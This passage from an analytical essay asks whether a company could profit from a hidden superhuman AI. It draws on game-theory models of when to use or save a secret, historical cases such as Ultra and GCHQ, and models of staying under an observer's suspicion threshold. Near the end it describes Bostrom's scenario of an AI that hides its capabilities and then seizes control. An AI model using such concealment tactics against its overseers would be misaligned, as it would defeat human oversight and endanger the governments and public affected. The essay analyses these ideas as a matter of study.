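If the company would certainly exploit a hidden AI, then seeing nothing unusual is strong evidence against one. The probability of a quiet result is 0.2 with the AI and 0.95 without it, so the posterior, meaning the probability after the evidence, is

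(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 1.1%

If there is only a 50% chance that the company would exploit the AI, the probability of a quiet result when it has the AI is the average of 0.2 and 0.95, or 0.575, and the posterior is about 3.1%. The observer learns much less from the same quiet accounts. An anomaly is also weaker evidence, because an idle AI would not cause one.

| Chance that the company would exploit a hidden AI | Probability of a hidden AI if nothing shows | Probability of a hidden AI if an anomaly shows |
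|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1% | 46% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 31% |
| 10% | 4.6% | 12% |
| 0% | 5% | 5% |

The 80% figure is generous. If the company used its AI only for research on the next one, the chance of any visible sign might be close to the 5% for an ordinary company. Observers who looked only at sales and releases would then have little reason to treat it differently from a company whose AI was idle.

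Watching for longer helps only up to a point. Suppose a company exploiting its AI has an independent 80% chance of showing an anomaly each quarter. After several quarters without an anomaly, observers can rule out a company that is exploiting its AI in ways that show. But they still can't distinguish a company that is leaving its AI idle from a company without one, because their results look the same. In the example with a 50% chance of exploitation, the probability of a hidden AI falls from 5% to 3.1% after one quarter without an anomaly and to 2.7% after two, then levels off at about 2.6%, even after ten years.

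## When to use a secret advantage and when to save it

A company may leave its AI idle to wait for a better moment. Using a secret brings a gain now, but the company may lose whatever it could have gained from the secret later. GCER's *Oh what a tangled web we weave…* (2013), an article from an economics research centre at Georgetown University, calls this the "use it and lose it" property of information. Governments that had broken codes faced this problem long before AI.

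### Enigma

During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read messages that German forces had enciphered with a machine called Enigma. The British called the intelligence from this and other important enemy ciphers Ultra. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later became the official historian of British intelligence in the war, described how much the British gained in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992). From June 1941 they could read the German navy's messages with little delay, and they steered convoys away from the U-boats. U-boats had sunk 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to the end of June, but they sank an average of 120,000 a month in the second half of the year. By one calculation, this saved about 350 ships.

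Using secret intelligence to sink enemy ships is much more conspicuous than using it to steer convoys away from U-boats, because a U-boat captain who finds an empty stretch of ocean learns very little from it. Decrypted Italian messages helped the British find the ships that supplied Erwin Rommel's army in North Africa, and before and during the British offensive of November 1941 the share they sank rose from 20% to 50%. Before attacking a convoy, the British would send a reconnaissance aircraft over it so that the crews would think the aircraft had found them.

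Winston Churchill, the prime minister, still worried about the secret. According to Finest Hour (2011), a magazine about Churchill, decrypts had revealed the routes and timings of two convoys bound for Benghazi, which the British sank that month. Churchill asked Stewart Menzies, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, about a naval signal from Malta that had given details of a convoy. Menzies reassured him that the signal had followed an aircraft sighting.

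The British also had strict rules about who could receive Ultra and how they could use it. In a later talk also titled *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1993) judged these rules pretty effective. The Germans were suspicious enough to hold inquiries from time to time. The Italians even warned them that the Allies were behaving as though they could read German ciphers, but the Germans dismissed the idea because they thought it was impossible to read Enigma regularly. Hinsley said they were almost right, because it took machines more sophisticated than anyone had imagined. So outsiders had noticed an anomaly and suggested the right cause, but the Germans thought that cause too unlikely for the warning to change their minds.

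Historians dispute the well-known story that Churchill knew the Luftwaffe was going to bomb Coventry in November 1940 and did nothing, to protect Ultra. If true, it would be a perfect example of saving a secret. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, cited one author who believed the story and two historians, Michael Howard and David Kahn, who rejected it.

A secret advantage can also disappear while its owner is saving it. The codebreakers lost access to the German army's Enigma messages in early December 1941. When the U-boats returned to the North Atlantic in the autumn of 1942, they were using a new key that Bletchley Park could not read until December, and Allied shipping losses rose sharply. If the British had held back too much in 1941, they could not have made up for it in 1942.

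### Stakes, stealth and persistence

In a 1979 paper, Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, analyzed when to use a resource that could surprise an opponent, such as a cracked code, a double agent or a new weapon. Using it risks revealing it, so the owner has to decide whether today's opportunity is good enough to justify that risk.

Axelrod illustrated the choice with a game in which a die sets the stakes and waiting costs money. A player who acts on every roll makes $7 on average. Waiting for a three or more raises the average to $8.25, the best possible result. Holding out for a six loses $3 on average, because the wait costs more than the prize.

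In 2014 Axelrod and Iliev, in *The Timing of Cyber Conflict*, adapted the model to cyberattacks. These often depend on a software flaw that the target doesn't know about and would fix if it did. The model uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| s | Stakes | What the owner would gain by using the resource now |
| T | Threshold | The lowest stakes at which the owner uses it |
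| G(T) | Gain | The average gain on the occasions when the owner uses it |
| S | Stealth | The probability that the resource is still usable next period if the owner uses it now |
| P | Persistence | The probability that it is still usable next period if the owner does not use it now |
| w | Discount factor | What a dollar next period is worth today |
| V | Value | What the resource is worth to its owner, counting all future uses |

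The owner knows today's stakes and how often each level of stakes occurs, but not when the next big opportunity will come. In any period, the stakes reach the threshold with probability Pr(s≥T). The owner then gains G(T) on average and has a probability S of keeping a resource worth V next period. If the stakes are too low, the owner gains nothing now but keeps the resource with probability P. The value is therefore

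V = Pr(s≥T)[G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s≥T)]wPV

Collecting the terms in V on one side gives

V = Pr(s≥T)G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s≥T)w(P − S)]

The numerator is the average gain per period. In the denominator, 1 − wP is the loss of value from time alone, and the other term is the extra loss from use.

Axelrod and Iliev again set the stakes by rolling a die, so each value from 1 to 6 is equally likely. They set w at 0.9 and assume that using the resource halves its chance of surviving, so S = P/2. The table shows the value of each threshold for a resource likely to expire soon and for one likely to last.

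| Use the resource at stakes of | Chance of using it each period | Average gain | Value if P = 0.1 | Value if P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 100% | 3.5 | **3.66** | 5.88 |
| 2 or more | 83% | 4 | 3.52 | 6.32 |
| 3 or more | 67% | 4.5 | 3.19 | **6.52** |
| 4 or more | 50% | 5 | 2.68 | 6.37 |
| 5 or more | 33% | 5.5 | 1.98 | 5.64 |
| 6 | 17% | 6 | 1.09 | 3.88 |

If persistence is 0.1, the owner should use the resource at once, whatever the stakes, because it will probably be gone next period. If persistence is 0.9, the owner should wait for stakes of 3 or more.

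The threshold comes from comparing the value of using the resource now, s + wSV, with the value of saving it, wPV. The owner should use it when s is at least w(P − S)V, the future value that using it puts at risk. With a persistence of 0.9, the threshold is 0.9 × 0.45 × 6.52, or about 2.6, so the owner needs a roll of at least 3. With a persistence of 0.1, the threshold is less than 0.2.

In the same formula, high persistence raises P, so the owner has more to lose by acting, and low stealth widens the gap between P and S. Both make waiting more worthwhile. If persistence is 0.8 and stealth is 0.1, the best threshold is 3, but if stealth is also 0.8, using the resource does it no harm and the owner should use it every time. A reconnaissance flight over a convoy raised the stealth of Ultra, so it made sense for the British to act on less important messages.

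Rare, large stakes favour waiting because they increase V. Suppose the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With a persistence of 0.9 and a stealth of 0.45, the future value at risk is about 10, so the owner should wait for a 16 or 32.

Axelrod and Iliev compared the model with real cases. The computer worm Stuxnet disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. It relied on four unknown software flaws, so its persistence was probably low, and it was stealthy enough to escape detection for 17 months. Under the model, it is best to use such a weapon quickly, as Stuxnet's makers apparently did.

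They think China made a mistake in September 2010, when it stopped exporting rare earths, minerals used in electronics, to Japan after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. China controlled 97% of the world's rare earth exports. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, and China lost an advantage that might have lasted for years.

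These cases illustrate the model but test it only weakly, because Axelrod and Iliev already knew what had happened when they estimated each resource's stealth and persistence. In the model, high enough stakes can also justify any attack, which is how Axelrod and Iliev explain a hasty Iranian cyberattack on the oil company Saudi Aramco.

The model also assumes that the owner can't control the stakes, but a company with a superhuman AI might be able to create its own opportunities. It could also use the AI in several ways at once, and the formula gives a different answer for each. Research on the next AI is almost invisible from outside, so its stealth is close to its persistence, and the company should do it even when the immediate gain is small. Bidding for a competitor at a suspiciously perfect price has lower stealth, so the company might save that for an especially valuable competitor.

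Outsiders therefore can't conclude much from a quiet period in which the stakes were never high. Axelrod and Iliev warn potential victims against judging their vulnerability by what they see when stakes are low or moderate, because an attacker may be waiting for higher ones.

### How long an AI lead lasts

A hidden AI stops being an advantage once rivals have something as good, so its persistence depends largely on how fast they catch up. Some software flaws last a long time. Axelrod and Iliev cite research on two web browsers, where others independently rediscovered only 3% to 5% of the flaws over three years. If rediscovery were the only risk, such a flaw would have a yearly persistence of about 0.98.

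AI leads have been much shorter. Epoch AI found that the top place on its capabilities index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median holder kept it for about seven weeks. Open models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best models overall by about four months.

These figures give a rough estimate of persistence. If half of all leads end within seven weeks, and a lead has the same chance of ending each week however long it has lasted, then its monthly persistence is about 0.65 and its yearly persistence is about 0.006. A company that expected one good opportunity a year should use its lead on whatever opportunity it had now, because it would almost certainly lose the lead before the next one. Axelrod made a similar point about peacetime, when important events are far apart and a resource may expire between them.

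If opportunities come every month, the company has more reason to be selective. The next table repeats the die example with monthly opportunities and a discount factor of 0.99 a month, under the same assumption that using the AI halves its chance of remaining an advantage.

| Time by which half of such leads have ended | Monthly persistence | Best threshold | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 0.65 | 2 or more | 5.3 |
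| 4 months | 0.84 | 3 or more | 6.7 |
| 1 year | 0.94 | 4 or more | 8.4 |

A company with a seven-week lead should pass up only the smallest gains. But if the stakes doubled with each face of the die, as in the earlier example, even this company should wait for one of the three highest faces.

A hidden lead could last longer than a public one for two reasons. Some models that reached the top of the index replaced one from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini, so a company's lead can last longer than a single model's. The public leads were also small, typically about seven weeks of progress. Rivals would need a year to match a hidden AI that was a year ahead, even if its owner made no further progress.

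Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to catch up. Once a company releases a model, competitors can test it, train their own models on its answers and see that its approach works. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 about four months after OpenAI released o1-mini. If OpenAI had kept its reasoning models secret, DeepSeek might have needed longer or might have been working on something else. Meanwhile, the hidden AI could speed up its owner's research and extend the lead.

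But the index covers only models that outsiders can test. A rival may have a hidden AI too, in which case the company's lead is smaller than it thinks or doesn't exist. That possibility lowers persistence and makes early use more attractive. The lead can also shrink when employees change jobs or rivals act on rumours, as OpenAI did when it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem.

Axelrod and Iliev describe a similar effect in the market for software flaws. The more people are paid to look for flaws, the sooner somebody else will find a given one, so its owner should use it sooner and for lower stakes. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year looking for better AI. A company in a close race should therefore be less willing to save its secret than one that is far ahead, which makes it more likely to give itself away.

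### When suspicion builds up

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, each use carries a separate risk, no matter how often the owner has used the resource before. But real observers remember earlier uses, so a competitor may ignore one lucky bid and become suspicious after the fifth.

*Strategically Acting on Information* (Wang, 2024) models this choice with a guessing game. In each round, one player guesses what the other will do and earns 1 point if right. The guesser secretly knows the answer every time but can miss on purpose. The observer estimates the guesser's success rate from the results so far and ends the game for good if the estimate exceeds a limit.

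Suppose the observer starts with an estimate of 1 in 11, as though she had already seen one correct guess and ten wrong ones, and ends the game if her estimate goes above 25%. The best plan depends on the guesser's discount factor, which is how much a point in the next round is worth now.

| Discount factor per round | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Below 0.755 | Guess right three times in a row, after which the observer ends the game |
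| Between 0.755 and 0.819 | Guess right twice, miss twice, then guess right twice, after which the observer ends the game |
| Above 0.819 | Guess right twice and miss twice, then repeat one right guess and three misses for ever |

An impatient guesser takes every available point until the observer ends the game. A patient one keeps the observer's estimate at or below 25% forever, giving up three points out of four to avoid being cut off. A guesser between these extremes misses a few times to allow one extra success, then takes what it can. This is worthwhile because the observer's initial estimate leaves some room for suspicion to grow, so the first deliberate success after the opening run requires only two misses instead of three.

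The chance of losing a lead makes a company less patient. If half of all leads end within seven weeks and there is one round a month, the company's effective discount factor is about 0.65 × 0.99, or 0.64, so it should take all it can. If half last more than four months, the factor is about 0.83, and the company should restrain itself for as long as its lead lasts. A stricter observer can make restraint less attractive. With a limit of 10%, the guesser would need a discount factor above about 0.93 to keep the game going forever.

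The main weakness of the model is that the observer follows a mechanical rule. Wang concedes that a real person would probably notice a regular pattern of several misses followed by a success, which doesn't look like guessing. Every success is also worth the same amount, so the guesser never has a reason to save one for a bigger prize, whereas Axelrod's model is mainly about when to do that.

People may not be good at hiding an advantage even when doing so would benefit them. Lee (2023), in *Feigning ignorance for long-term gains*, tested this in a laboratory with a two-stage game of hide-and-seek. Some seekers could see where the hider had gone. If they went straight there in the first stage, the hider might become suspicious and refuse to play the second. When the second stage was worth more, a seeker who knew the hiding place could do better by pretending not to.

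A substantial share of the informed players failed to pretend they were uninformed, although pretending would have earned them more and they had largely predicted the hiders' suspicion correctly. They improved only moderately with practice. The hiders had accurate beliefs and mostly chose the best response to them. These results suggest that a company might give itself away through impatience, even if waiting is the best strategy in the models. But the experiment tested individuals in a short game, whereas a company can set rules for its staff or have the AI decide when to hold back.

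Pretending convincingly is another skill. In *Pretending not to know*, Mazor and colleagues (2026) asked people to play Battleship and Hangman while pretending not to have information they had been given. The players fooled other people, but a statistical analysis showed signs of overacting. Statistical analysis might similarly expose a company that deliberately made its results look ordinary, even if those results passed a casual inspection.

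Observers play a more active part in Anderson and Smith's *Dynamic Deception* (2013). One player knows which of two states of the world is true, and his rivals have to learn it from his actions, which they see only through random noise. The more intensely he exploits what he knows, the more he earns immediately and the faster they learn. The model includes some insider trading, like that in Kyle's model, as a special case.

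Anderson and Smith prove that the game has only one equilibrium, whose form depends on the ratio rσ²/M². The discount rate r includes any risk that the game will suddenly end, σ² measures the noise, and M is the greatest intensity with which the informed player can act. If this ratio is at least 1, he acts as if there were no future, because he is impatient or his actions are well hidden. If it is below 1, he holds back while his rivals are unsure which state is true, and acts at full intensity only when they are sufficiently convinced of the wrong state.

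They also calculate that if the rivals start out thinking the two states equally likely and M is very large, the informed player can expect to earn 99% of the total value in a little over 1.5/r years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, with no risk of a sudden end, that is about 15 years. After that, there is almost nothing left to earn, although the expected time for the rivals to become completely certain is infinite.

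A company that might soon lose its lead would earn its gains much faster. If half of all leads end within seven weeks, r is about 5.3 a year and the company would earn nearly all it could in about three and a half months. If half end within four months, it would take a little over eight months. Gains that large and fast are the easiest for outsiders to detect, so short leads make a company's use of its AI more conspicuous as well as weakening its reasons to save it.

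The informed player can also spend resources to make his actions harder to see. Anderson and Smith find that he should usually spend the most when his rivals are least sure, and less as they learn the truth. By this reasoning, a company with a hidden AI would spend heavily on its cover story at first and let it lapse once most people had guessed.

The game behind these results differs in two important ways from the case of a company with a hidden AI. The rivals in the game know from the start that somebody is better informed, and are unsure only what he knows, while outsiders may not suspect that a hidden AI exists. The game is also purely competitive, so every dollar the informed player gains is a dollar his rivals lose. A company that uses its AI to invent a cheap battery makes its customers better off as well.

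*Deception Under the Veil of Noise* (Noor and Payró, 2026) drops the assumption that observers know about the deceiver. In its example, an animal listens to a forest and tries to decide whether a predator is approaching. The predator can take a step when the forest is already noisy, which reveals nothing, or when the forest is silent, which adds a sound.

If the animal thinks a predator is unlikely, a perfectly patient predator may move only under cover of natural noise and leave no trace. If the animal is already suspicious, the predator has to make some extra noise in equilibrium. In the kind of equilibrium Noor and Payró study, this extra noise produces streaks, and the longer a streak has lasted, the more likely it is to continue.

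A patient company could use its AI only when outsiders already had another explanation for its success, such as an industry boom or a popular new product, much as someone sneaking through a forest steps only during other noises. But this would hide the AI less well than noise hides a footstep, because the extra sales would still make a good month look even better.

Noor and Payró mention a real attempt to hide in ordinary market activity. The luxury group LVMH tried to take over its competitor Hermès. French law required disclosure of stakes above 5%, so LVMH bought 4.9% of the shares at a time, directly and through financial firms. The attempt failed when Hermès noticed how little of its stock was still being traded.

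## Whether an unused secret capability is a form of power

A company that keeps waiting for a better moment may never use its AI. According to the argument's first premise, its secret then gave it no advantage, because a hidden capability helps a company only if the company uses it. The premise depends on what counts as an advantage, even though it seemed nearly true by definition, because people often say that someone has power without meaning that he is using it.

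### Having power without using it

In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), the political theorist Peter Morriss treated power as an ability to bring about outcomes. An ability can exist when nobody is exercising it, just as a parked car can have a top speed of 200 kilometres an hour. Morriss called the mistake of equating a power with its use the "exercise fallacy", an idea he borrowed from the philosopher Anthony Kenny. Political scientists make this mistake if they measure power only by who wins actual decisions, because they miss anyone who could have won but never needed to contest one.

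Morriss also warned against the "vehicle fallacy", the mistake of equating a power with the thing that provides it. A trained AI is a file of numbers, and a company that has the file but no computers to run it on can't use it. The political scientist Keith Dowding replies that judging power by resources isn't a fallacy if we measure the resources relationally, by comparing them with what other people have. By that standard, a superhuman AI gives its owner a lot of power if no rival has one, and much less if they all do.

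Morriss distinguished ability from ableness, which is what someone can do in their actual circumstances. A company's AI may have the ability to design medicines, but the company isn't able to use it for that if all its chips are needed to serve customers or its leaders don't trust the AI enough to switch it on. On this analysis, a company with an idle superhuman AI has power, provided it could use the AI effectively when it chose.

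A government deciding whether to worry about a company wants to know what the company could do next month, and it can't learn that from last month's sales. A power the company hasn't used can therefore still matter to the government, even if it has no effect today.

### Three kinds of advantage

The claim that idle concealment gives no power treats three different advantages as one.

| Advantage | Does the company have to use the AI? | Do others have to know or suspect? | Available while the AI is idle and secret? |
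|---|---|---|---|
| Gains in the present | Yes | No | No |
| Influence through what others expect | No | Yes | No |
| The option to act later | No | No | Yes |

A retired boxer in a bar is in a similar position. He wins prize money only if he fights, and strangers are careful around him only if they recognise him. But he can defend himself against an attacker whether or not anybody knows who he is. The first premise is correct about his prize money and wrong about his ability to defend himself.

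### Influence needs an audience

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about the second advantage in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He argued that the ability to hurt someone is most useful for bargaining while its owner holds it in reserve, and that a successful threat never has to be carried out. An unused capability can therefore be very powerful, but only if the other side knows about it.

A secret capability may give its owner power if others merely suspect that it exists. Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but its neighbours assume that it does. Appearances can also mislead people about who is stronger. *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) describes the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Cold War navies. Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns on deck in plain view, while American ships looked unimpressive but had far superior technology inside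 the hull. A company that loudly markets a mediocre AI might similarly have more influence over a government than a company with a secret superhuman AI.

Telling people about a capability can destroy its value. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, give the example of America's highly successful tracking of Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. US leaders kept it secret because they feared the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. A spy ring then revealed it to the Soviets, and the United States needed years to recover some of what it had lost. Announcing such a capability without proof may also achieve nothing, since the other side can dismiss the claim as a bluff.

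*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) argues that a state in a long peacetime rivalry is more likely to disclose a secret capability when the capability could be duplicated, so that losing it would matter less, and when it is doubtful that the adversary could respond with countermeasures. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States exposed Soviet lies about the incident by revealing that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications. Green and Long's earlier essay suggests that both conditions held in this case. The interception method was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their procedures.

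These conditions also apply to a company facing its government, with some changes. A hidden AI would still work after the government learned of it, unlike a method of tracking submarines that depends on the other side's ignorance. But the government could inspect the company, restrict its supply of chips or seize the AI. Those measures may be much easier than redesigning a fleet of submarines, so the company has a reason to keep the AI secret. That reason is weaker if the company expects the government to take years to act, as the SEC did with Madoff, or if it could quickly build an equally good replacement.

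The company might also want the government to protect it from foreign spies or give it large contracts, which the government could do only if it knew about the AI. That is one reason to tell a few officials and nobody else, as Kokotajlo expects a company to do.

Green and Long also suggest that a state can show what a capability does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective but fed them false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. OpenAI used part of this approach, without deceiving anyone, when it published its model's proofs but kept the model private. A company that planted false information about its AI would, unlike the Pentagon, be deceiving its own government, which can be a crime.

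### The benefits of looking weak

Keeping a capability secret preserves surprise but reduces its influence on an opponent. In late 1950, China moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea to fight the American-led United Nations forces. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) describes how they marched over mountain roads and stood motionless whenever an aircraft appeared, under threat of being shot by their officers. The American command thought there were at most about 70,000 of them. On 24 November, General Douglas MacArthur launched an offensive meant to end the war by Christmas, and a mass Chinese counterattack shattered it.

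Schelling found China's secrecy hard to explain. If China had wanted to stop the American advance, it could have sent its army in openly and early. Instead, it chose a surprise attack "with stunning tactical advantages but no prospect of deterrence". The political scientist Slantchev explains the choice with a model in which a strong party sometimes does better by looking weak.

In the model, one party knows whether it is strong or weak and demands a share of some prize. Its opponent can accept or fight, and before fighting she can pay to prepare. Suppose the first party has these chances of winning a fight:

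| First party | Opponent unprepared | Opponent prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 25% |
| Strong | 80% | 50% |

Suppose also that preparing costs the opponent 10% of the prize, and fighting costs each side another 10%. Preparing would improve her chances by only 5 points against a weak party, which isn't worth the cost, but by 30 points against a strong one. If q is the probability she gives to facing a strong party, she should prepare when

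30q + 5(1 − q) > 10

which means when q is above 20%.

With these numbers, the strong party can make a bold demand for 70% of the prize or a modest demand for 50%, as a weak party would. The bold demand reveals its strength, so the opponent refuses two times in three and then fights prepared. She always accepts the modest demand. Both choices are worth 50% of the prize on average. If the opponent initially thinks strength and weakness are equally likely, the strong party makes the modest demand a quarter of the time. If it did so more often, she would see more than a 20% chance that a modest demand came from a strong party, and she would prepare.

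Slantchev also finds that feints become rarer as surprise becomes more valuable, because an opponent with more to fear from a surprise takes precautions on weaker evidence. If the strong party's chance against an unprepared opponent rises from 80% to 90%, the opponent starts preparing once her suspicion reaches 14%, and the share of feints falls from 25% to 17%.

A company with a hidden AI may face much less suspicion than this. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that a company has one, and would prepare only if it thought the chance was above 20%. If the company behaves like an ordinary business and accepts the usual rules, the government has no reason to prepare, even if it realises that a company with such an AI would behave the same way. Slantchev warns against concluding that an opponent is weak just because it hasn't shown its strength.

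The model fits the Korean case only loosely. Slantchev says his account leaves out complicated politics in both countries, and that war may already have been unavoidable by November. The model also involves two parties with directly opposed interests, while a government and a company usually share some interests.

Keeping an unused AI secret can still help a company by preventing a response. While nobody knows about the AI, legislators have no reason to pass a law against it, officials have no reason to seize it, and rivals have less reason to speed up. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* similarly describes concealing military systems as a way to delay an adversary's response. The company gets this benefit without producing any output that outsiders could detect.

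Suppose a company could earn $15 billion by using its AI this year, but doing so would reveal the AI and create a 40% chance that the government seized it. If the company still had both the AI and its lead next year, it could earn $100 billion that year. If the lead were certain to last, using the AI now would be worth $75 billion ($15 billion plus 60% of $100 billion), while leaving it idle this year would be worth $100 billion. The $25 billion difference comes entirely from avoiding the risk of seizure.

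The company should wait only if its lead has more than a 37.5% chance of lasting the year. If leads end at the rate they recently have on Epoch AI's index, that chance is less than 1%.

### The discovery that GCHQ kept to itself

Researchers at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, but the agency kept it secret and did not use it.

Two people writing in cipher had always needed to share a secret key first. Armies and banks sent keys by courier, which was expensive and risky. James Ellis of GCHQ realised that the recipient could do part of the work. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* explains the idea with padlocks. Bob hands out open padlocks and keeps the only key. Anyone can put a message in a box and snap one of his padlocks shut, but only Bob can open it, so he never has to send his key to anyone.

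In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis says he proved in a 1970 report that the idea was possible but didn't know enough number theory to make it practical. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, who had just joined GCHQ from Cambridge, heard about the problem and solved it in half an hour. In his method, the recipient multiplies two prime numbers and gives out the result, which anyone can use to scramble a message. Unscrambling it requires the original primes, which are extremely hard to find from their product if they are large enough. Cocks's friend Malcolm Williamson wrote up a different solution in January 1974.

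GCHQ shared the work with its intelligence allies but didn't use it. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks says the agency thought seriously about using his idea and decided, correctly at the time, that it was too expensive. The method needed much more computing power than ordinary ciphers, and computers were still slow.

Outsiders soon found the same ideas. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and in April 1977, about three and a half years after Cocks, three researchers at MIT described the method now called RSA. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* says that Diffie and Hellman's ideas underlie most of the security protocols regularly used on the internet. GCHQ didn't reveal its own work until December 1997, a month after Ellis died.

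Secrecy may have brought GCHQ some benefit. Ellis pointed out that cryptographers, unlike most scientists, realise the value of their work by telling possible adversaries as little as they can. If GCHQ had published Cocks's method in 1973, foreign governments could have developed it to protect their own messages. But they would have faced the same slow computers, and once RSA was published a few years later, the secrecy protected very little.

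The losses are easier to identify. *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (Singh, 1999) reports that Williamson wanted to go public in 1976 to block a patent application by Diffie and Hellman, but his managers overruled him. They regretted it by the early 1980s, when the technology's commercial value had become clear. In 1996 the company behind RSA's products was sold for $200 million. GCHQ also missed a chance to impress new customers. It considered an announcement in 1984, when it wanted to sell its security services more widely, but the uproar over *Spycatcher*, a retired intelligence officer's memoirs, made the managers cautious.

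Even this unused secret leaked a little. Diffie heard a rumour about it, probably through the US National Security Agency, and in September 1982 he went to Cheltenham to ask Ellis in person. Ellis said only that "you people did much more with it than we did".

GCHQ gained little at the time because it didn't use the discovery, and the secret gave it no influence over people who didn't know about it. It had only the option to use the method once computers improved, and outsiders published the same ideas before then. So in this case it is nearly true that an unused secret capability gives no power. But the case is a weak test for a superhuman AI, because GCHQ left its discovery unused when the computers of the time made it impractical. In Morriss's terms, GCHQ had the ability without the ableness. A company that could switch on its AI tomorrow would have a much more valuable option.

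### Why the option might fail

The option might also fail the first time the company tries to use it. Holmes notes that a weapon so secret that nobody practises with it under realistic conditions may perform badly or not work at all. This happened to the US Navy at the start of the Second World War with a secret magnetic device for setting off a torpedo underneath a ship. Before the war, the navy had tested the device against a real target only twice, in 1926, and one of the two shots failed. In combat the device often went off too early or not at all, and the navy took until late 1943 to fix this and the torpedo's other faults.

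A company could test its AI extensively in private. It could give the AI problems with known answers, simulate trades using past prices, and use the AI for internal research to see whether it is good at it. But past prices don't react to the AI's trades, and simulated voters or regulators may behave differently from real ones. To find out how people will respond, the company has to try the AI on them, which gives outsiders a chance to notice.

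Secrecy also makes planning harder. Green and Long describe classified war games in which the players learn nothing about a secret capability and have to trust that it will work. One American wargamer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust". If only ten people at a company know about its AI, the sales staff can't prepare to sell what the AI makes, and the lawyers can't prepare for lawsuits.

Even if the AI works perfectly, using it on a large scale again risks exposure. If outsiders would notice and stop the company after it had made $10 billion, the option to make money this way is worth only about $10 billion, even if the AI could have earned a hundred times as much. An idle AI therefore gives the company less power than its abilities suggest, unless the company can do something so large that outsiders' response would no longer matter.

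### One decisive use

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes such a case in *Superintelligence* (2014), though in his scenario the AI seizes control for itself rather than being used by a company. After improving itself, the AI enters a "covert preparation phase", in which it makes a plan, hides how capable it has become and pretends to be cooperative. In the last phase, it is strong enough to act openly, and people may learn what it can do only when they can no longer stop it.

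If a company could do the same, exposure would come too late for anyone to respond. The argument's fifth premise would then be false even if observers correctly identified the cause within an hour. The company would also have no reason to make smaller gains first, so observers might see nothing unusual until the end. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the stakes would be higher than everything the secret could earn later, so it would make sense to use the secret even if that exposed it.

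One objection is that the preparation would be visible. A plan to defeat governments or take over an economy might need factories, materials, money and people, and most of those leave records. Bostrom's AI is supposed to be clever enough to hide them, but suppliers, banks and neighbours would hold much of the evidence, and the AI would have to deceive or avoid all of them. The objection is weaker if the decisive action needs only software running on computers the company already owns.

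The plan would also have to work the first time, without a full rehearsal. If it had ten steps and each had an independent 95% chance of success, the whole plan would have about a 60% chance of working. A failure would expose the company to every government it had threatened. A superhuman AI might make better plans with fewer steps, but not even the company could be certain of that beforehand.

A decisive action also requires an enormous lead over everyone else combined, and Hanson doubted that a team like the Omegas could have one. A rival whose AI was only slightly weaker could help governments detect or resist the plan.

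The people in charge might also refuse. Bostrom observes that humans seldom bet all they have on an even chance of doubling it, and executives who are already rich have a lot to lose. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. A few prominent people wanted to threaten or attack the Soviet Union before it could build its own, but the government never did. That restraint is only modest evidence about a company, since the American monopoly was public and the United States had few bombs at first.

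Exposure may matter less if others can't undo the gain from a secret use, even if that use isn't decisive on Bostrom's scale. Jane Street lost its secrecy and stopped trading in India, but so far it has kept most of the money it made there.
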